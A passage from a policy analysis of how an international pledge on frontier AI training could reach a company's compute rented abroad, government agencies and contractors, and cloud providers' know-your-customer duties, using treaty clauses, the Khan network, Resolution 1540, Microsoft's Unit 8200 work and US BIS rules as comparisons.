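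Under a duty of effort, State A would be in compliance if it licensed large runs, checked payments to foreign cloud providers and punished evasion, even if Alder still managed to train a model in secret. Its partners would have a valid complaint only if they could show that State A had been careless. Under a duty of result, State A would be in breach whenever one of its companies exceeded the ceiling without notice, however careful the state had been. Partners would prefer a duty of result, but a careful government might refuse to sign a commitment that a single dishonest company could make it break. I expect negotiators to settle on a duty of effort with some listed minimum measures, because those are easier to check than diligence in general.

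### Five treaty clauses applied to Alder

In treaties on weapons, space and bribery, governments have tried several ways of covering conduct abroad. Applied to training runs, these clauses lead to different conclusions about Alder.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (text reproduced by NTI, 1993) requires a member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state. Abroad, the member must extend its criminal law to acts by "natural persons, possessing its nationality", meaning individual citizens but not companies. Under a similar rule, Alder would be covered while its engineers worked in State A. If it moved them to a foreign office, State A would have to be able to prosecute the engineers who were its citizens, but not Alder itself.

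Many members haven't reported doing even that much. According to the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, 132 of 193 members have reported criminal law that covers acts abroad, and nine more have reported law that covers them in part. The other 52 had reported no such law 28 years after the convention took effect. The number with full coverage rose by only ten in twelve years, from 122 in 2013. These figures rely on members' own reports and don't show whether members enforce the laws.

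Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention obliges each member to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". Whether Alder's foreign office is under State A's jurisdiction depends on whether "jurisdiction" refers to places or to everyone State A may regulate. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2023), the convention's review conferences have asked members to cover citizens and companies abroad, but only "if constitutionally possible". That wording suggests that members don't think the article clearly requires it. Britain's Biological Weapons Act applies abroad to any "United Kingdom person", including companies incorporated in the UK. A similar law would let State A prosecute Alder wherever its staff worked, but not a subsidiary that Alder had incorporated in another country.

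The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), or INFCIRC/153, uses almost the same phrase for nuclear inspections. Under it, a state accepts inspections of nuclear material in all its peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". The agency tracks the material itself, and when uranium moves to another country, responsibility for it can move too. If inspectors tracked chips in this way, each of Alder's clusters would be its host state's responsibility, and State A would have nothing to declare. Uranium can't be used remotely from another country, so the drafters had no reason to plan for a case like Alder's.

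The nuclear model's accounting rule would still be useful. Under the full text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the state must keep its own accounts of all covered material, which the agency then checks with independent measurements. State A could keep a running total of Alder's compute in the same way if the treaty counted compute by user as well as by location.

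In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires states to provide more information. They must describe fuel-cycle research that the government controls, even if it involves no nuclear material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. This duty applies wherever in the world the research takes place. A state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide some information that it may be unable to obtain, including information about certain private research on its territory, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). Neither duty covers research that a private company, such as Alder, does in another country.

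Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is much stricter. It makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, which states must authorize and continually supervise. Nobody has to prove that the state directed the launch. A comparable clause on AI would make State A answer for Alder's run as long as Alder counted as its company. But the treaty doesn't define "national activities", and states have argued for decades about which activities belong to which state.

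Such supervision can let a state punish a company without being able to undo what the company did. The US communications regulator refused to authorize four tiny satellites from Swarm Technologies, a small American company, because they might be too hard to track. Swarm launched them anyway in 2018, from India on an Indian rocket. When the regulator found out afterward, it fined the company $900,000 but could not bring the satellites back. State A could punish Alder in the same way, but the model would already exist.

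The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 concerns companies that bribe foreign officials, so its drafters expected much of the conduct to happen abroad. Article 4 requires each member to be able to prosecute an offense committed even partly on its territory, and under the official commentary, an extensive physical connection to the territory isn't needed. A member that prosecutes its nationals for other offenses abroad must do so for bribery on the same principles. When several members could prosecute, they must consult if one of them asks. Under a territorial rule like the one in Article 4, logging in from State A to start the run would probably be enough for jurisdiction.

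| Clause | Alder's engineers work from State A | Alder's engineers work abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII | Covers the company and its engineers | Covers only engineers who are State A's citizens |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Covers the company and its engineers | Unclear, depends on the meaning of "jurisdiction" |
| INFCIRC/153 | Probably misses the clusters, because the chips are abroad | Misses the clusters unless State A controls the work |
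| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Makes State A responsible for the run | Same, if the run is a "national activity" |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, Article 4 | Covers the run as conduct partly on State A's territory | Covers it if State A prosecutes its nationals for other offenses abroad |

Alder could also pay a foreign proxy to train the model. The two weapons conventions deal with this by banning assistance as well as the main activity. If State A's pledge did the same, Alder would commit an offense at home when it paid the proxy or sent it training data, even if State A had no power over the proxy.

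### The centrifuge-parts factory in Malaysia

The network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan tested the nuclear rules much as Alder would test an AI pledge. Khan had helped build Pakistan's nuclear weapons program and later supplied uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network bought parts and services in several countries, and many of its suppliers made only a few components each.

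One supplier, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), made parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, at a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. According to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, placed the order, which was worth about 13 million ringgit ($3.4 million). Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, oversaw production. SCOPE shipped the parts to Dubai. In October 2003, Western governments had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where they found some of the parts, which were bound for Libya.

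Tahir knew what the parts were for. SCOPE said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police accepted this. The Malaysian authorities said they learned of the order in November 2003 from American and British intelligence officers. Tinner later said he had been passing information to the CIA. The CIA may therefore have known about the factory well before the Malaysian government did.

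Malaysia had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had an inspection agreement with the IAEA, but that agreement covered nuclear material, and the factory had only machined aluminum. The treaty also restricts the supply of specially designed enrichment equipment, but that duty falls on states, and Malaysia had no export-control law that properly applied it to private firms. Malaysia had also not yet signed an Additional Protocol. Pakistan had never joined the treaty and denied any part in the network. Outsiders have not publicly proved that Pakistan had the kind of control over Khan's sales that the ICJ's test would require.

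States treated the people involved very differently. Malaysia held Tahir without trial under a security law from 2004 to 2008. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan after a televised confession, and the government didn't let foreign investigators question him directly. Switzerland prosecuted Tinner, his brother and their father under its own law on war material and convicted them in 2012, almost nine years after the ship's diversion. A rule based on nationality worked there because Switzerland had a suitable law and the suspects. It would have done less about Tahir, because Sri Lanka, his only obvious state of nationality, had little to do with the business.

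Malaysia's position was closer to that of Alder's host states than to State A's. The factory was on Malaysian territory, but Malaysia had no clear law and no reason to think that an ordinary-looking order was part of something larger. Tracing would be harder for AI, though, because investigators could seize centrifuge parts from a ship and trace them to the factory by their markings, while Alder's model can leave the host country over a data line.

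### Resolution 1540

On 28 April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It addresses much of what had gone wrong in Malaysia, though it does not mention Khan. Every UN member must prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or transferring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and from helping or financing such work. Members must also control exports, transshipment and related services, and secure sensitive materials. The council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds states that never joined the relevant treaties, including Pakistan.

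The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This definition avoids the question of whether Khan was really working for Pakistan. If the government had authorized the sales, the duty not to support non-state actors would not clearly apply, but if it had not, Pakistan had to have a law against the sales. An equivalent rule would require all three of Alder's host states to outlaw undeclared frontier runs, whether or not they had joined State A's treaty.

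It would not necessarily make State A regulate Alder abroad. Resolution 1540 doesn't expressly require members to apply their laws to nationals in other countries, although the committee that monitors it records whether they do. The resolution also leaves each state to decide which laws are "appropriate" and "effective". Malaysia passed a comprehensive export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act, only in 2010, six years after the resolution.

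A Security Council resolution on AI would be quicker than persuading every possible host to join a treaty. But the United States and China can each veto it, so they would have to agree on the rule before they could impose it on anyone else.

### Subsidiaries, dual nationals, minority stakes and moves

All rules based on nationality depend on which companies and people count as State A's nationals. Suppose Alder sets up a wholly owned subsidiary, Alder East, in one of the host countries, and Alder East rents the clusters and hires local engineers. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the ICJ linked a company to the state where it was incorporated and had its registered office, and refused to let Belgium sue on behalf of the Belgian shareholders of a Canadian company. By that test, Alder East is a national of the host country.

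The International Law Commission's (2006) articles on diplomatic protection, which cover a state's right to bring claims for its nationals, keep this rule but add an exception for shell companies. If foreigners control a company that does no substantial business where it is registered, and its management and financial control are both in one other state, the company is treated as a national of that other state. Alder East would fall under the exception if it existed only on paper, but not if it had a real office and staff. The articles determine which state may bring a claim, not which state may regulate, so State A could choose a wider test for its pledge, such as the ultimate-parent test in the American remote access rule.

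State A could also regulate the parent instead of the subsidiary. It could forbid Alder to let any company it controls start a large run without notice, and punish Alder at home if one did. Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 is similar: a company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery by people acting on its behalf, including abroad. This gives State A a company it can fine, and is less likely to conflict with the host's law than a direct order to Alder East.

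Dual nationality can make a citizenship rule hard to enforce. Suppose an engineer with passports from State A and from a host state outside the treaty leads the run for a local company there. State A may treat her as its citizen and make her conduct a crime, but the host may also treat her as its citizen, see nothing wrong with what she did and refuse to extradite her. State A's law would then affect her only if she left the host state or had property in State A. A territorial rule covers a foreign engineer who lives in State A only until he leaves, and a citizenship rule does not reach him after that.

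When a laboratory's owners all hold minority stakes, there may be no controlling company to punish. Suppose Alder and two companies from other treaty states each own a third of a laboratory abroad, which trains a model with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a rule based on majority ownership, no state would answer for the run. If the compute were divided by shareholding, each owner would report 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the ceiling, even though the whole run is well above it. All three states would have to count the whole run, even if it was then reported three times. But a passive investor with 5% of the shares may know nothing about the laboratory's training plans, so the duty to count a run would have to depend on a minimum stake or some other sign of influence, such as a board seat or a right to the finished weights.

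Alder could also transfer its headquarters and registration to a country outside the treaty after the first of its three clusters had finished, and complete the run as a foreign company. If the test were only Alder's nationality when the run crossed the ceiling, State A would not be in breach. A duty that began when Alder signed the first rental contract for a planned run of that size would already cover the plan before Alder moved. State A would still have to enforce it against whatever Alder had left behind, such as an office, a bank account or engineers who stayed.

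## How can a pledge reach government agencies and their contractors?

If State A's defense ministry, rather than Alder, rented the three clusters and trained the same model, the legal argument would be much simpler. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, whatever a state organ does is the state's own act. State organs include ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies, local governments and officials of every rank. Renting chips is a commercial act, but it is still an act of the state when a ministry does it. State A's partners wouldn't have to prove that anyone had ordered the run or been careless about it, as they might with a private company.

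State A also can't avoid responsibility by giving an agency a separate legal identity. Under Article 7, it is responsible even when an agency exceeds its powers, so it would be responsible for a run that a military laboratory started against orders. Article 6 may leave one gap. If State A lent a research unit to a government outside the treaty, and that government alone directed the unit's official work, a run by the unit could count as the other government's act.

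The partners' difficulty is finding out about the run. A ministry can classify the contract, pay for it from a secret budget and forbid the provider's staff to discuss it. State A's regulator could demand Alder's accounts but may have no right to see the ministry's accounts.

### What Chinese tenders revealed

Some of the best public evidence of state bodies seeking restricted computing power comes from procurement notices. For its August 2024 article *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, Reuters examined more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases and found that at least eleven state-linked entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services as the provider but dealt with it through Chinese intermediaries.

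Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. It bought the account through a company called Yunda Technology, so AWS's customer records may name only Yunda.

AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws, and renting out the chips remotely was legal at the time. One state-backed center had bought an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3, an Anthropic model. Anthropic said it did not allow customers in China to use Claude, although foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could use it in supported countries. Sichuan University was buying access to OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI said Azure's service operated under Microsoft's policies, and Microsoft didn't respond.

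AWS gave a more specific answer about a vocational college in Fujian. The college had paid 85,000 yuan for an account that, according to its tender, gave access to clusters with more than 4,000 A100s. That sum would have rented that many A100s for a few hours at most. AWS told Reuters that most of the money went to skills training and that the small cloud portion used none of the restricted chips. AWS could apparently check what an account had used, even one sold through an intermediary, once a reporter had pointed to it.

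Only one of the eleven entities asked to rent a large cluster for itself. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each. At the efficiency assumed for Alder, those 4,000 chips would take about 240 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and six and a half years to reach 10^26. Tsinghua University planned to rent about 80 chips, and another university rented a single server for four months.

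It is also unclear how much of this was foreign compute. Tan writes that the eleven entities sought cloud services in third countries, but Reuters mostly doesn't say where the chips were. A company in Hefei, China, filled the USTC order, and Reuters could not identify the cloud provider, so those chips may have been in China.

Reporters could find these purchases because the buyers had published their tenders. A military unit planning a secret run probably wouldn't publish one, so the eleven cases are better evidence about universities and civilian institutes than about armies.

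### Universities, state companies and laboratories

Many of the eleven buyers were neither ministries nor ordinary private companies. If a pledge covered only "the government", the parties could argue for years about whether that included bodies like these.

The legal status of public universities varies by country. If State A's universities are part of the state administration, State A is responsible for any model they train. If they are independent bodies, it normally isn't, even if the government paid for the chips. Two treaty partners could therefore have different obligations for the same kind of training run.

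Changan, a state-owned carmaker on Reuters' list, was looking for a retailer to set up accounts for OpenAI's models on Azure. State ownership alone doesn't make a company's acts those of the state, so China would probably not be responsible for such a purchase.

A laboratory staffed by the defense ministry is clearly a state organ, but governments also hire companies to run military laboratories. For example, the US government owns the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, but a private contractor operates it. If State A had a similar laboratory, its partners might have to show that the ministry had ordered a particular run.

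The drafters could avoid much of this argument by listing the bodies the pledge covers and adding a test based on money and control. The pledge could also cover any run for which public bodies pay more than half the cost, or whose finished weights a public body has the right to receive. It would then cover Alder whenever Alder trained a model under a defense contract. Universities might object to the extra reporting, but very few could afford a run large enough to require it.

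### What Microsoft knew about an intelligence unit

A cloud provider can know which government it is serving and still misunderstand what that government is doing. Microsoft's work for Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence unit, is a well-documented example. The work involved storing and analyzing intercepted phone calls, not training a frontier model.

The main account is +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian from August 2025. It draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources. According to these, Unit 8200's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021 and won his support for a separate, customized area of Azure. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft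 servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The military also used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence, according to Associated Press reporting cited by Fortune.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. The leaked documents describe daily contact between its engineers and the unit. One intelligence source said staff at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit was running out of space for audio files and could easily guess the rest. Microsoft says it understood the work as cybersecurity and did not know the unit was storing civilians' calls. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

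Microsoft's first review was inconclusive. In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

Microsoft ordered a second review after the August investigation. On 25 September its president said in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the reviewers had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. They had examined financial statements, internal documents and messages, but had not opened the customer's files. Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

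Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and kept its other business with the ministry. The rights group Access Now complained that the company had not said which services it had cut off. By then the unit had apparently moved the archive of stored calls, which held as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the unit seems to have done so within days of the August article.

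Microsoft's local staff were also a weak point. Several employees managing the unit's projects had served in it or were reservists, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). The inquiry examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the army. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promised better checks before signing national security contracts and a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries.

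A large training run would be easier to notice in business records than an archive of phone calls. On a bill, stored audio looks much like any other stored data, but an order for 12,000 chips for 100 days is conspicuous. Reviewers could find the chip count and dates without opening any files. They would still need a reason to look, which in the Unit 8200 case came from a leak. Cutting off the service might also come too late, because the customer could quickly move a half-finished model, which is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the archive Unit 8200 apparently moved in days.

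A government may also decide that using a foreign cloud carries too much legal risk. Israel's justice ministry warned in 2022 that lawsuits abroad could force providers to hand over data they store, and that foreign courts might restrict the providers' services to Israel. State A's defense ministry might keep its most sensitive runs on its own machines for the same reason.

### National security exemptions

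Many AI laws exclude military and intelligence work. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. *Recital 24*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms that this includes private entities, so the exemption can cover a defense contractor as well as a ministry.

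Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the Act's exception conflicts with a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, which limited such exceptions to purely governmental activity. EU countries also have no common definition of national security, and critics fear that governments will stretch the term to cover work such as border management. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty between states, contains a similar exception.

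A system that police or civilian agencies also use must still comply with the AI Act. That safeguard would do little to protect a pledge on training. Suppose State A's pledge had the same exemption, and the defense ministry hired Alder to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the ministry later let Alder sell the model, a law on AI products could apply from then on, but State A's partners would already have missed the chance to be notified of the run.

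According to Verfassungsblog, companies are unlikely to find it profitable to build separate national security systems just to avoid the AI Act. This is less reassuring for frontier training, because a government can pay for a training run whether or not the model makes money. A broad exemption would therefore leave out some of the runs that State A's partners have most reason to worry about.

A government may refuse to sign a pledge that gives its military secrets no protection, but the protection can be narrower than a full exemption. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model nuclear inspection agreement, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as fueling a submarine. It must tell the IAEA about the activity, promise not to use the material for weapons, and report the material's total quantity and composition. The IAEA gets no classified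 details and cannot veto the military activity. A similar clause would let State A's ministry keep the purpose and location of a run secret, but not its existence or size.

### Declarations, contracts and managed access

If the pledge covers military runs, someone in State A has to declare them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to name a national authority that deals with the convention's inspectors and with other members. State A could give a similar office the right to demand records from every ministry, including the intelligence services. Each year a named official would sign a list of all large runs by public bodies and the total number of chips those bodies own or rent, at home and abroad.

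This office would hold some of the state's most sensitive information, which would make it a target for spies. Agencies might also hide runs from it. But once State A had signed a declaration, it could not excuse an omission by blaming one ministry, because a ministry's acts count as the state's own. The partners could also compare the declared totals with chip sales and providers' records.

Procurement rules could help the office get its figures. Every public contract for a large amount of computing, or for a model trained to order, could require the supplier to report the final user, the location and the number of chips. The supplier would have to include the same duty in its contracts with resellers and subcontractors. US defense contracts already have a similar rule for cyber incidents. Contractors must report them within 72 hours, and many subcontractors must report them too. Such a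 clause would require an intermediary like Yunda to tell the provider who an account was for.

State A would need to exempt small purchases to keep the paperwork reasonable, and to add up each agency's small orders so that none could split a large order to qualify for the exemption. The rules would work better against carelessness than deliberate evasion, because an agency that wanted to hide a run could leave the clause out of a secret contract.

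State A's partners would still want to check the declaration themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction or control, including a military base. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, which allows it to put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. It can let inspectors pick a sample of rooms instead of opening all of them. If it refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

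At a military data center, inspectors could count covered racks of chips and check the power supply without learning what the models were for, though the visit would reveal the cluster's location and approximate size. They would also need a way to tell whether any run had exceeded the ceiling, which is a separate technical problem. If State A had built the data center on a military base in another country, the host might have no right to enter, so State A would have to agree to inspections there in advance.

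Timing would be a bigger problem than it is for chemicals. Under the convention, a state can wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site. Traces of a chemical may survive four and a half days of cleaning, but operators can stop a training run and delete its logs in minutes. Managed access would be much more useful if the data center had already been keeping records that its operators could not alter. States have also only practiced managed access for surprise visits to suspected sites in exercises, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

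## What do know-your-customer rules ask of cloud providers?

A provider that rents chips to Alder, or to State A's defense ministry, knows how many chips the customer ordered, for how long, and who paid, even if the ministry classifies the contract. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires the provider to verify the customer's identity, and find out who is behind the customer, before and during the service. The rule may also require the provider to report what it learns. Under the American proposals, those reports go to the US government, not to the customer's home state.

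### The model from banking

Banks have worked under KYC rules for decades, because governments want to stop criminals from moving money under false names. An American bank must take a new customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and check them against documents or databases. Since 2018, when a company opens an account, the bank has also had to identify every individual who owns at least 25% of the company, and one person who controls it. The bank then monitors the account and must report any suspicious transaction to the Treasury, usually within 30 days, without telling the customer.

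Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar scheme for companies that rent out computing power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the US government. The government would need to hire people able to run the scheme, and to persuade other countries to adopt it. The main difference from banking is that a bank checks everyone who opens an account, while these duties would apply only to customers renting enough compute for frontier training. The government could change that threshold as the technology changed.

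American financial firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. But very few cloud customers rent 12,000 chips for 100 days, so a government could read every report about them.

### The American proposal of January 2024

The US government first considered KYC rules for cloud companies because of hacking. Attackers rent servers, use them to break into American networks, then abandon them for others before investigators can identify the attackers. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed on 29 January 2024, addressed this problem and included new duties on AI training.

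Every American IaaS provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, email, telephone number and source of payment. It would also record the IP addresses the customer logged in from. A corporate customer would have to say where it was incorporated, where it would use the service from, and who its beneficial owners were. BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it.

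The provider would then verify these identities, with documents or by other means, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer and the owners were. If it couldn't, its program would have to set out when to refuse, restrict or close the account. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners. If the customer and all its owners turned out to be American, the rule would no longer apply to the account.

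Providers would keep the records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. That might be long enough for a hacking case, but it is rather short for a treaty, because State A's partners might not suspect an undeclared run until a model appeared years later.

A provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent program. If the provider learned that a reseller was not doing so and had not corrected the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Shenzhen University, for example, bought its AWS account through Yunda Technology. If Yunda counted as a reseller, it would have had to verify and record the university's identity, and AWS would have had to make sure that it did.

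Under the AI duties, a provider would have to report to the Commerce Department within 15 days of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A foreign reseller would send its report to the American provider, which would have to pass it on within 30 days of the transaction. In one of BIS's examples, the customer's agreement to train the model on the provider's machines triggers the duty. A report could therefore arrive before training began, which State A would need for a prior-notice pledge.

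The report would contain much of what a treaty partner would want to know:

- the customer, its beneficial owners and its source of payment
- the estimated number of operations in the run
- the expected start and end dates
- the type of chip
- how the customer protects the finished weights, and any thefts or leaks in the past four years

A provider would have to report only runs it had "knowledge" of, but BIS defined the word to include awareness that something is highly probable. A provider that deliberately avoided the facts would also count as knowing them. Providers would have to tell BIS each year what tools they used to detect such training runs. BIS did not prescribe particular tools, so a provider with weak ones might honestly report very little.

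BIS left the exact definition of a reportable model for later. In the meantime, the executive order behind this part of the proposal defined it as a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, on a cluster in a single data center capable of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about 100,000 H100s. Each of Alder's three clusters has 12,000, so Alder's run would have fallen outside the definition even though its total is above 10^26. Other customers could avoid the definition in the same way, by splitting a large run across several smaller sites.

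BIS also proposed "special measures", which would let the Commerce Secretary order American providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country where many customers or resellers were involved in hacking. A measure would last for up to a year unless the Secretary renewed it. But under the proposed text, providers would have at least 180 days before they had to act. Alder's clusters run for 100 days each, so a customer like Alder could finish before losing its account. The only grounds for a measure were malicious cyber activity, so undeclared training alone wouldn't qualify.

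The definition of a provider leaves the largest gap for foreign compute. BIS excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, as several companies had asked. The rule would have covered an American company's branch in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian subsidiary with the same managers and machines. It also would not have applied to Japanese or Malaysian companies renting out their own chips. Tencent and ByteDance got their largest known foreign clusters by renting from such companies. Washington would have learned more about foreigners who use American clouds than about rentals in third countries.

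### One executive order revoked, one still in force

The proposal is based on two executive orders. President Trump signed Order 13984, on identity checks and special measures, on 19 January 2021. President Biden's Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 added the training reports and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

The older order is still in force. It depends on a national emergency, which a presidential notice in the Federal Register extended for another year in March 2026. BIS could therefore still complete the identity checks and special measures, but it would probably need a new legal basis for the AI training reports, which are the most useful part for a pledge.

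*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted as of March 2025. There is no public sign that BIS has since finalized or formally withdrawn it. American providers are not required to follow it.

More recent proposals have given customer checks a smaller role. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote use of restricted chips much as it controls their export, but it isn't mainly a know-your-customer law. ChinaTalk's recommendation and two of the eight agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared are closer to the 2024 proposal.

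### Screening conditions that come with the chips

The United States has also tried to use conditions on chip sales to get foreign data centers to check their customers. These conditions can cover a Malaysian or Emirati provider that the 2024 proposal would not have covered, because the provider needs American permission to buy the chips.

In 2024 BIS opened its Data Center Validated End User program, which lets approved foreign data centers receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their security and their current and expected customers, and agree to regular reporting and on-site reviews. Each approval covers a particular data center, so the US government can examine that data center's customers before the chips arrive, and can withdraw the approval if the operator breaks its commitments.

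In May 2025 BIS issued guidance to help chip sellers recognize suspicious buyers. It advised them to find out who owned a data-center customer and whether the site had enough power to run the chips. BIS also warned that a seller might need a license if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers with military-intelligence or weapons purposes. The guidance doesn't require data centers to identify everyone who logs in.

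BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) concerned chips going to China itself. For certain chips, BIS stopped presuming it would deny a license and began reviewing applications case by case. Applicants also had to show that the buyer screened its own customers. The US government was therefore relying on a Chinese company to check who used the chips, and American officials would find it hard to verify the result.

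The remote access rule of November 2026 adds a due diligence duty for some providers. All these conditions depend on control over the chip supply. State A doesn't make advanced chips, so it couldn't impose similar conditions on the companies that rent to Alder.

### Five ownership tests applied to one chain

A provider can verify a customer's documents perfectly and still not learn who will get the model. Suppose Finch Compute, a company registered in another country, rents a cluster instead of Alder. Larch Holdings, registered in a third country, owns 45% of Finch, and eleven local investors own 5% each. Alder owns 70% of Larch, and Alder's founder owns 60% of Alder. Under a private contract, Alder pays for all of Finch's computing, decides what Finch trains and receives the finished weights.

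The simplest test is to check the registered name. Finch is a foreign company and its name appears on no list, so this test misses Alder.

The result of a 25% ownership test depends on how the provider counts shares held through a chain of companies. If it multiplies the stakes, Alder has 31.5% of Finch (70% of 45%), which is above the threshold. But the 2024 proposal applies the test to individuals, and the founder has only 18.9% (60% of 31.5%). If the provider instead looks at who controls each block of shares, the founder counts as controlling 45% of Finch, because the founder controls Alder, Alder controls Larch, and Larch holds the 45%. BIS wrote "owns or controls", which favors the second method, but it did not specify how to count through a chain.

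A 50% ownership test misses Alder because Larch owns only 45% of Finch. If Larch bought another 6%, the result would depend on how ownership is counted. Multiplying the stakes would give Alder 35.7% of Finch, well below half. But the US Treasury's method for sanctions treats any company at least half-owned by a sanctioned party as sanctioned, along with any company that it at least half-owns in turn. By that method, Larch would be treated as Alder, and so would Finch, because Larch would own more than half of it.

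The remote access rule depends on where the **ultimate parent's headquarters** are. Larch is by far the largest shareholder in Finch, with 45%, but it may not count as a parent. If it doesn't, Finch is its own ultimate parent, and its headquarters are abroad. If Larch held 51%, the chain of ownership would lead to Alder and State A.

A test of **control by contract** depends on who pays for the compute, who directs the work and who receives the weights, regardless of who owns the shares. It clearly covers Alder. The AI training reports in the 2024 proposal had a similar scope, covering transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person".

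| Test | Larch owns 45% of Finch | Larch owns 51% of Finch | Larch sells its shares, but the contract remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered name | Misses Alder | Misses Alder | Misses Alder |
| 25% beneficial ownership | Catches the founder if control counts | Catches the founder if control counts | Misses both, unless the contract counts as "substantial control" |
| 50% ownership | Misses Alder | Catches Alder if counted link by link | Misses Alder |
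| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Probably misses Alder | Catches Alder | Misses Alder |
| Control by contract | Catches Alder | Catches Alder | Catches Alder |

The contract test works best in theory, but it is the hardest for a provider to apply. A provider can check ownership because share registers are often public and it can demand a certified copy. It has its own contract with Finch, but not Finch's contract with Alder, and Finch could deny that the second contract exists. State A, unlike the provider, can order Alder to hand over its copy. A low ownership threshold is useful mainly as a reason to ask more questions. For example, a provider that finds that a foreign AI company has a 31.5% stake in its customer can ask who will receive the model.

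### The suspended 50 percent rule

The US government has already tried to restrict companies by ownership as well as by name. Restrictions under its Entity List used to apply only to the companies on the list, so a listed company could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule, often called the affiliates rule, that extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones.

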